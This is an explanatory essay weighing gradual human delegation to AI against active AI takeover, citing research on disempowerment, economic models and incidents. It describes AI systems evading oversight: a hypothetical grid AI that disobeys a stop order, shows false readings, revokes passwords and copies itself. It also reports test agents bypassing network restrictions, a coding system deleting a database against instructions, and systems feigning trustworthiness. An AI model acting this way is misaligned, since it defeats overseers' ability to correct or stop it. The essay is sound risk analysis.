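# Losing Human Control by Delegation or by AI Takeover: Which Is the Greater Danger?

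## What the two pathways are

In the study of AI risk, loss of control means that no one can direct or stop advanced AI systems any longer. Researchers describe two main ways this could happen. People may hand over more and more decisions to AI because they benefit from doing so, until no one can steer the result. Or AI systems may act against human wishes and prevail. People who take both possibilities seriously disagree about which is the greater danger.

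An electricity grid can illustrate both pathways. Suppose an AI system runs a country's grid: it balances supply and demand, schedules repairs, and chooses which districts lose power when supply runs short. The system did the work better than people, so over ten years the grid company has laid off most of its control-room staff to save money. One winter the system starts cutting off the same few towns night after night. The off switch works, but nobody left at the company can run the grid by hand or judge whether the cuts are a fault or are needed to keep hospitals running elsewhere. The managers see on their dashboard that total outages are down, and they leave the system alone.

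In the takeover version of this example, the same towns lose power in the same winter, but the company's control room is fully staffed. The operators study the pattern of outages, conclude that it is wrong and order the system to stop. It does not stop, and it shows them false readings. It has also revoked the passwords they need to isolate it, and a copy of it is already running on machines they do not know about.

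In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first grid is a case of passive loss of control and the second of active loss of control. In a passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI until effective human oversight becomes impractical or impossible, without the AI opposing them. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or people may trust the system so much that they stop checking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even with reason to doubt it, adds to that trust. Competition also encourages delegation, because a firm or government that keeps humans in its decisions may fall behind one that does not. The extreme case is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step and permanently.

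In an active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. They may do this because someone designed or instructed them to, or without anyone intending it. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize enough power to disempower humanity.

Recent definitions still include both kinds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers scenarios of "passively ceding control" as well as those in which AI systems undermine control in pursuit of their own goals. Writers differ more on how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. The 2025 safety report's definition covered only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the 2026 edition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes as its starting point,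 requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower threshold, requiring only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that by this wording loss of control has arguably happened already. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.

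The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, also sets a low threshold for loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel was writing about a real event, which shows how hard it can be to tell the two pathways apart. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats this as a warning about agents whose goals conflict with human intentions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that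 the failure was one of corporate oversight. Both readings can be true, because the agents got around their restrictions and, as the panel acknowledges, people had neglected basic security.

### Control on paper and control in practice

An AI system is aligned if its aims match what the people it serves intend, and misaligned otherwise. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment from control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They argue that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will remain controllable, but that a misaligned system may also be controllable if the safeguards around it are good enough.

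The example of the grid with no engineers complicates the first half of that claim. The grid's AI might be perfectly aligned with the company and would obey any order to stop, but no one is able to tell whether to give that order. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that solving alignment will prevent both kinds of loss of control. Uuk and colleagues do not face it because they define control as the developer's ability to predict and steer the system, and they leave passive loss of control out of their study.

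Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act, whether formally or in practice. Uuk and colleagues describe its degrees using a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, an AI system running a power grid carries out the literal order, so "cut demand in the north by a tenth" might black out a hospital. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and spares the hospital. Under intention-based control, it works out what the operator was trying to achieve and does that. Under delegated control, the last level, it acts on what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience is unsafe and full delegation amounts to loss of control, so developers choosing a level in between have to trade one problem against the other.

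People can delegate a task without losing control of it. A hospital board, for example, delegates surgery to surgeons but can still suspend one. Control here means effective control, the practical ability to direct, correct or stop a system, as opposed to formal authority over it. The managers of the first grid have lost effective control, although they keep all their formal authority. Humans can also lose control without an AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption alone can cause such a loss, and criticizes work on the subject for often leaving control undefined.

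The first grid also lacks an accountable human, meaning a person who understands a decision well enough to change it, has the power to do so, and answers for the result. Putting a name on a form meets only the last of these conditions. A company can easily have people who each meet some of them but no one who meets all three. Its chief executive may answer to parliament for the blackouts and have the power to order a change, yet not know what change to order. A junior analyst may understand the fault but have no authority to fix it.

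### What counts as a catastrophe

Either pathway could end in mass death, human extinction, or permanent disempowerment with everyone still alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not kill anyone, and could instead lead to outcomes ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

The usual term for the worst outcomes, existential catastrophe, covers extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Many people will find it odd that this includes a future in which people are comfortable but permanently powerless, but not an AI-made pandemic that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors free to rebuild. Part of the dispute about which pathway is worse is about whether this classification is right.

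Most losses of control would be smaller than this. Stix and colleagues propose grading them by severity (how many people a scenario affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions from governance documents. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

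- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a threshold that US agencies used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

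Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction. The mildest would cost about $30 billion, so none of them is a mere deviation.

The scale is useful for telling a deleted database from the end of the world, but it neglects human disempowerment, which this debate most needs it to cover. Its upper boundary is defined as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, which ought to include disempowerment. In practice, Stix and colleagues set disempowerment aside because of its "uncertain nature", and they measure both dimensions with a single estimate in dollars. A slow loss of human influence during an economic boom would hardly register on such a measure, or might even register as a gain.

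The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which strike suddenly, from accumulative risks, which build up gradually. This distinction concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, whereas the safety report's distinction between active and passive loss of control concerns whether AI systems oppose people. Decisive risks will often be active and accumulative risks passive, but not always. A system that quietly gathered money and permissions for ten years to escape oversight would be both active and accumulative. Passive loss of control could also lead to a sudden catastrophe, for example if a power grid that people had slowly stopped understanding collapsed in one night.

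### Where the contrast came from

Much of the present debate goes back to *What failure looks like*, an essay the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in March 2019. He thought failure would probably look different from the stereotype of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise, and he described it in two stories.

The first pathway, "going out with a whimper", arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error can teach a machine to reduce reported crime but is much worse at teaching it to prevent crime, because the measurements don't distinguish real safety from suppressed complaints. Machine learning widens this gap by making the search for whatever scores well far more powerful. Companies, police forces and legislatures adopt such systems, and their results improve on paper. For a while people notice the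 distortions and correct them. Then the corrections become too complex for human reasoning, and systems trained in the same way take over the task. People really are getting richer at this stage, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. States that slow adoption fall behind economically and militarily.

The second story, "going out with a bang", concerns influence-seeking. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system seeking influence would perform well in order to be used more widely. Selecting for systems that seem trustworthy would only reward them for appearing so. Such systems remain useful and look harmless until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and afterwards people cannot get rid of the systems that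 remain. Christiano also allowed for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and it is ignored.

These stories do not fully match the later definitions. *What failure looks like* assumes that people have failed at alignment, whereas a passive loss of control can happen with systems that do just what their owners ask. Even in the whimper, the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing their own targets eventually works against large attempts at reform. The whimper can also turn into the bang. When the researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that readers were coming away with no idea that robot armies might be involved, Christiano agreed that a forcible takeover would follow soon after things went badly wrong, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

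In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that once people have handed all the work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options. He added that together the AIs could clearly stop people from taking the work back.

### Three meanings of "greater danger"

One way to compare the dangers of delegation and takeover is to ask which is more likely. This is awkward to forecast because one can lead to the other. If a long period of gradual delegation ends with AI seizing power, both have happened, and two forecasters who expect exactly the same events may classify them differently.

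"The greater danger" can also mean the worse outcome. Which outcome is worse depends partly on facts, such as whether people could ever recover, and partly on values, such as how much worse it is to be extinct than to be well fed but powerless.

The question can also mean which danger deserves more effort now. That depends not only on which is likelier and which is worse, but also on how much others are already doing, whether more work would help, and how soon it will be too late. The *International AI Safety Report* found that unintended active scenarios had received the most attention from researchers, so someone could think takeover both likelier and worse and still want the next researcher to work on delegation. Someone else could expect control to be lost slowly through delegation, believe that this leaves decades to change course, and fund alignment first.

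## The case that giving decisions to AI is the greater danger

Those who consider delegation the greater danger argue that people could give up control without intending to. Companies, ministries and armies each decide whether a person should still check what an AI system does, and in many cases the checking doesn't seem worth the time and money.

### When a firm stops checking

Suppose a company uses an AI system to control the chemicals at several cities' water plants, and pays engineers to review the system's decisions before they take effect. Dropping the review would save the company *s* dollars a year, but add a yearly chance *p* of a disaster that the engineers would have prevented. The total loss to everyone harmed would be *L*, and the company would bear only a share *q* of it.

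On average, then, dropping the review costs the company *q·p·L* a year and costs everyone together *p·L*. A company that looks only at its expected profit drops the review when

*s* > *q·p·L*

but society as a whole should accept this only when

*s* > *p·L*.

If the saving falls between these two amounts, the company gains by dropping the review and society loses.

As an invented example, suppose dropping the review saves a company $2 million a year but adds a 0.1% annual chance of a disaster that would cause $10 billion in losses, 5% of which would fall on the company. The expected loss to everyone is $10 million a year, five times the saving, so the review is well worth its cost. But the company's share of that expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so it drops the review and comes out $1.5 million a year ahead on average.

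A share of 5% is plausible. A company worth $500 million can lose no more than that before it goes bankrupt, which is 5% of a $10 billion loss. With these figures, the company would keep its engineers only if it bore more than a fifth of the loss.

The managers are unlikely to learn otherwise from experience. A disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening each year happens about once in a thousand years, so nearly every manager who drops the review will retire without seeing one. If a thousand companies dropped the review, together they would save $2 billion a year and cause, on average, one $10 billion disaster a year.

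Now suppose the firm has a rival, and that either firm, if it drops its review, passes the $2 million on to customers as lower prices. If only one firm does this, it takes business worth $3 million a year in profit (another invented figure) from the other. If both do, neither gains customers, and each still bears its $500,000 share of the risk it has created. The table shows one firm's yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, relative to its result when both firms keep their reviews.

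| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm keeps review** | 0 | −3.0 |
| **Firm drops review** | +2.5 | −0.5 |

The firm and its rival are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by dropping the review whatever the other does, so both drop it and each loses $500,000 a year, although both would prefer that both kept it. A conscientious manager who keeps the review anyway loses $3 million a year, and eventually either gives in or loses the business to someone less careful. Competition also makes legal liability less effective. Without a rival, the firm would keep its review if it bore more than 20% of the loss from a disaster, but with one it would have to bear more than 30%.

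A rule that binds both firms would solve the problem only if it also covered every other serious competitor. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) see the same difficulty in the race between AI developers. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they argue that even if the United States got its own companies to cooperate, the race would go on unless China and others cooperated too.

This model is about accidents, but the same reasoning applies to the worst outcome of delegation, a lasting loss of human influence. Companies have even less incentive to be careful about that loss, because one company's decision adds very little to it, and almost all of the added harm falls on the billions of people outside the company.

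Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a growing incentive to skip review. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but human time limits how cheaply anyone can check the result. They point out that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produced output that users could judge in seconds. But for long, high-stakes tasks, they expect it to become rational for a firm to deploy AI without checking its work, while the risk falls on everyone else.

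Catalini and colleagues also expect good reviewers to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks themselves, and AI takes over those tasks first. A grid company that hired no junior engineers for ten years would have nobody to promote to its control room. They warn that using one AI system to check another, in place of a human reviewer, creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

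Their model assumes that checking will remain slow human work. That is doubtful for a mathematical proof, which a simple program can verify line by line, but much more plausible for a hospital budget or a foreign policy, where people disagree about what a good result would be. They also argue that heavy investment in verification could let people keep up.

### Slow people in a fast economy

Human decisions also take time, and that time matters more as other work speeds up. If a factory takes 100 days to build and managers spend ten of those days making decisions, cutting out the managers would shorten the work by a tenth. If AI then reduces the other 90 days to one, decisions take up ten of the remaining 11 days, and cutting out the managers would shorten the work by about nine-tenths.

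Growiec and Prettner apply this idea to the whole economy. In their model, output *Y* depends on hardware *X*, which is whatever does physical work, and on software *S*, which is the information that directs the work:

*Y* = *F*(*X*, *S*), with *S* = *F*₂(*H*, *Ψ*).

Here *H* is human thinking and *Ψ* is thinking done by machines. As long as people must do some essential part of the thinking, *H* and *Ψ* are complements, and the limited supply of human thought holds back output however many computers there are. Once machines can do all of it, *H* and *Ψ* become substitutes. Computers can then supply as much thinking as the economy can use, and output can grow about as fast as people and machines can build computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put that pace at 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the world economy's historical growth rate.

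Managerial, political and military decisions are among the essential tasks, so growth on this scale is possible only if AI makes those decisions too. Growiec and Prettner call this an "AI takeover", but the economic route they describe is a passive loss of control, in which people let AI decide because others who already do so are outcompeting them. The AI systems need not be hostile or conscious. Growiec and Prettner also expect the change to be irreversible, since AI abilities would keep growing much faster than human ones.

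The model shows that explosive growth conflicts with human decision-making, but not that societies will choose the growth. A country could decide that 3% growth a year is enough and keep its ministers and managers. Growiec and Prettner doubt that such restraint would last, because some motivated group could always take the unused opportunity. Their calculations suggest that a benevolent planner deciding for all of humanity would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop AI this powerful at all if the risk could not be brought to zero. No such planner exists, and the firms and states that make the choice each have a reason to go ahead.

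Decisions given to AI become harder to take back over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how control could pass to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". AI systems first write emails and handle paperwork, then run projects, departments and eventually supply chains too large for any person to manage. Only more AI can keep up with operations run by AI, so reliance on it grows. Meanwhile people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and the economy comes to depend on AI much as it now depends on electricity, so switching the systems off would deprive people of their livelihoods. Armed forces also become unable to give up AI, because a military without it would lose to one that had it.

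*Superintelligence Strategy* itself shows some of the pressure. It advises states that integrating AI into military command and control is increasingly essential to their strength, though it also calls for care and meaningful human control. It does not rank gradual reliance above the other ways of losing control. It treats fully automated AI research as at least as worrying, and says that pursuing it at full speed would likely lead to a loss of control.

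### An economy that runs without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a story about what he calls the production web to explore who firms will eventually produce for if they keep automating.

The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and it soon replaces most managers, including some chief executives. Companies that automate less fall behind their competitors. The most automated companies deal fastest with each other, and a group of them in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing comes to supply everything its members need, so it can operate without any people. The group still sells people excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators who judge companies by consumer benefit have no case against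 it. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies go on using land, water and air until humans cannot survive.

Critch retells the story with different details, but it ends the same way each time. In one version, software engineers lose their work before managers do. In another, banks and regulators respond much better. Banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies are doing and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or decline in importance. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group gets there no matter who is in front, and if one person wanders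 off, the rest keep going. He argues that fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company will not stop a process that competition drives, because another will take over its part.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives a later version of the story in which the early years are more attractive. Most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, and average quality of life improves in almost every country. The turning point comes after that, and the people in the story have trouble seeing it. Critch and Russell compare the production web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate.

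The story's weakest step is from companies that need no human workers to companies that do not serve humans. People own companies, and an owner could presumably tell an automated one to spend its profits on hospitals. In the 2023 version, the companies' software has learned its aims by imitating business leaders, so it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Those aims served people reasonably well while companies needed workers and customers, but stop doing so once companies need neither. The production web therefore involves at least some misalignment. Whether systems that faithfully served their owners would avoid this result is a separate dispute.

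Critch gave a different answer in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He expects between 1 and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, and expects this minority to gain power as the economy automates. Even perfectly obedient AI systems could then help bring about human extinction, because some of the people they obey would not mind. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, he guesses that more than 1% of developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. This is a personal impression, not a survey result, and it is hard to know how many of these developers would act on their view.

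### Votes, purchases and the need for labor

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the case. It looks beyond companies to the other institutions people rely on, and makes a similar argument about the economy, the state and culture together.

They observe that these institutions, for all their faults, give people much of what they want, and that nothing guarantees this. People keep institutions serving them in two ways. The first is explicit, through voting and choosing what to buy. The second is implicit and easier to overlook. Economies need workers, governments need officials, soldiers and taxpayers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A ruler who wants to crush a protest has to find police officers willing to do it. Institutions have always needed people, so nobody has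 seen how they would behave without that need.

The next premise is that AI could remove this need. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, employers lose their reason to pay people. People's explicit influence then weakens too, because with less income they have less say as consumers. If AI systems run government offices and police the streets, officials and officers can no longer refuse an order. In culture, AI systems may produce most of what people read, watch and talk about, and whatever spreads best will survive even when it exploits human weaknesses.

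Kulveit and colleagues use tax revenue to illustrate how the state could change. Today a government that ruins its citizens also ruins its tax base. A government that got nearly all its money by taxing the profits of AI companies could fund itself whether or not its citizens were educated, healthy or employed. They could still vote, but the government would have much less to lose by ignoring them between elections, or by making elections matter less.

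Some countries already live on a source of income that needs few workers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. The comparison still supports the argument about influence, because Saudi citizens can live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers. Norway, however, was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, so institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. But Norway's government still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, and a government living on AI profits might not.

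Retired people are a more familiar problem for the argument. In rich democracies they do little paid work, yet they have great political influence and generous benefits. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that pensioners rely on institutions that still need their children to work, and that they won most of their rights when they were workers themselves. Still, the example shows that a minority can keep its influence without being economically useful, at least for a time.

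Two further premises explain why the losses would grow. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as selling addictive products, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. The economy, politics and culture also affect one another. Companies that rely on AI could use their wealth to shape laws and public debate. Weaker laws would let them automate further, and a culture that treats human judgment as slow and unreliable would make objections sound old-fashioned. Reformers would then find it harder to repair the economy through politics, because politics would have changed too.

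Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence the systems they live under, and eventually perhaps even the ability to secure what they need to survive. This conclusion requires more than dependence on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to regain it. The economic premises are mostly about the loss of influence. Whether people could regain it depends on whether they would still have the skills, money and bargaining power to do so when they wanted to.

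### Why some people put this danger first

In 2024, Critch estimated a chance of about 35% that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and go extinct as a result, and an additional 50% chance that it would go extinct by gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI. If both figures are right and humanity survives the first danger, its chance of extinction from the second is about 77% (50 out of the remaining 65). He also thought that people concerned about AI risk had neglected the slower process. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that someone can take sudden loss of control very seriously and still think delegation is more dangerous.

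One reason to consider delegation the greater danger is that it does not require hostile AI, whereas a takeover requires systems that have the wrong aims, hide them and are able to win. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, therefore treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment. This assumes that nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and Mowshowitz thinks several faster disasters are possible.

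Each step also looks sensible to the person taking it. A hospital is probably right to let an AI system schedule operations if the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff. It would be hard to write a law against such decisions without forbidding many that help people. No single decision transfers control of society, so anyone who objects to one will seem to be exaggerating.

The third reason is that, as in Christiano's whimper, there may be no moment when alarm seems justified. If an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory, its developers could treat that as an emergency, but no one would do so if the share of a country's decisions made by people fell from 60% to 58% in a year when incomes rose.

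This last reason also makes the argument difficult to test. Because the theory predicts good years before the harm begins, good years cannot count as evidence against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would help, such as AI's share of economic output. A better test would also track whether people can still reverse decisions when they try. Without such measures, a country benefiting safely from AI and one slowly losing control of it might look much the same for years.

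### Past automation and future resistance

The obvious objection is that people have heard this warning before, and AI may be no different from earlier machines. Machines have been replacing human labor for more than two centuries. Weavers and farm workers lost their livelihoods, often painfully, but new kinds of work appeared, and most people now live far better than their ancestors did.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines changed which work people did, whereas AI could reduce the economic role of human labor altogether. Tractors replaced farm workers but could not do office work, so people who left the farms could move to offices. If an AI system can do most mental work better than people, it could also learn new jobs as they appear. In Growiec and Prettner's terms, machines used to make human thinking more valuable by complementing it, but AI may now replace it.

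The AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, accepts this reply but lists its assumptions: AI will do most mental tasks better than people, firms will automate most valuable work, and people will not keep some high-level control over the systems. She considers these assumptions debatable but reasonable. One of her readers objected that human abilities change over time, since nobody could program a computer 500 years ago and few could have guessed how many people would learn to drive. That is true, but new abilities will keep people economically important only if AI cannot soon match them at a lower price.

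Whittlestone also separates income from power. A universal basic income might leave people richer than they are now, but it would not restore the influence that comes from being needed. So even if history showed that automation always makes people richer, that would answer only part of the argument.

Another objection is that people will fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and changes in public opinion. In their account, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has rarely happened with earlier technologies. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

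This is a good reason to doubt that the drift is inevitable, and it is directly relevant to the review-cost model, in which firms respond to prices but not to angry voters. But resistance would have to come early, while employers still need the workers who might strike against automation and armies still need the soldiers who might refuse orders. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions respond to people, these forms of pressure weaken as automation spreads. Early resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before such systems exist.

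## Automated decisions in war, finance and government

Delegation could also lead to disaster quickly. Gradual disempowerment would take years, but an automated system could make one terrible decision in seconds, or several systems could trigger each other. The danger arises when no one present understands what is happening and has the time and authority to stop it. This could happen while people still have influence over society.

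Some history is relevant to this faster version of the argument, because banks, armies and governments began letting machines make decisions decades ago. Most of those machines were far simpler than today's AI.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official account by the staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

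At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company left the selling to a program, which aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule is flawed because volume measures how much trading takes place, not how many people want to buy. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other programs pass the same contracts back and forth until volume doubles, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, passed contracts among themselves this way during the crash.

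By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Some individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

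In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the trades of every account in the E-mini market on the day of the crash with those of the three days before. The high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on ordinary days. They and the other short-term middlemen never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The crash did not require a malfunction, because the programs could fail in combination even if each did its usual job.

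*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, uses the crash as an early example of handing control to algorithms that "moved too fast for human oversight". That fairly describes the 13 minutes of selling but leaves out how the selling stopped. People had foreseen a runaway fall in prices and built a safeguard that worked in five seconds without human intervention. The crash is therefore evidence for automatic safeguards as well as against automatic trading, at least for failures that people have foreseen.

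### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

A person may notice that something is wrong when a system fails in a way nobody planned for. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning station near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computers rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

Petrov described the night 30 years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks so cleanly that he found it suspicious. Satellite radar operators told him they could see no missiles, but his instructions were to go by the computers. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, then waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right. He put his odds of being right at 50-50. He thought his colleagues, who had only military training, would have passed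 the alarm on as real.

Petrov knew enough about the system to doubt it, and he used evidence that procedure required him to ignore. He may not have prevented a war, however, because at least three levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm. The Soviet Union had also organized its nuclear forces to survive an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders would almost certainly have waited for real explosions before launching.

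On this reading, the Soviet system had several layers of people and a policy of waiting to protect it, as well as one man's judgment. A state that automated its warning system and also planned to launch before enemy missiles landed would give up both the layers of people and the waiting. Petrov's own odds also show that human doubt is unreliable. If the missiles had been real, the same doubt would have used up most of his country's warning time.

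### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. The government had years to correct this mistake.

For example, a student might earn $26,000 in six months and then be unemployed for six months, during which she truthfully reports no income and receives benefits. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights at $1,000 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She then appears to have hidden $13,000 of income, and she gets a letter about a debt she does not owe.

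The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. Public criticism was already heavy by then, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts, but the government kept raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019. Mothers told the commission about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

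Many people understood what was wrong. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against income averaging, but each ruling applied only to a single case. Ministers and senior officials could have ended the scheme at any time. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable how little interest anyone had taken in whether the scheme was legal. She also criticized government oversight agencies, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office.

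IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. Automation did increase the scale of the harm, and it removed staff who might have phoned an employer to ask when someone had worked. But a clerk who followed the averaging rule would have made the same errors, only more slowly, and people chose that rule and defended it for four years. Robodebt is better evidence of how institutions treat an automated process that saves money than of software outpacing human control.

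It also shows how much time and work it can take to establish who was responsible. The commission held 303 hours of hearings, questioned 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents. It reported more than three years after the government abandoned the method.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths in all.

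In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. They used the Maven Smart System, a platform built on software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven helped the Pentagon identify its most important targets and choose weapons for them.

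A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to consider each one, since many teams can work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war begins. But rechecking every target on the day would have taken a great many people, because even an hour on each would have come to 1,000 hours of work.

Press accounts largely agree that the military hit the school in Minab thinking it was attacking a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that "the physical site had changed", but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record. The accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake.

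In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was probably not to blame and that this looked like a familiar wartime human error. Such errors happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. GZERO Media reports that people have started to blame AI for failures even when there is no evidence that anyone used it.

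Later reports described a larger role for Maven. Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review also told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's article appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline names AI as the only cause.

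Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, and that people ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

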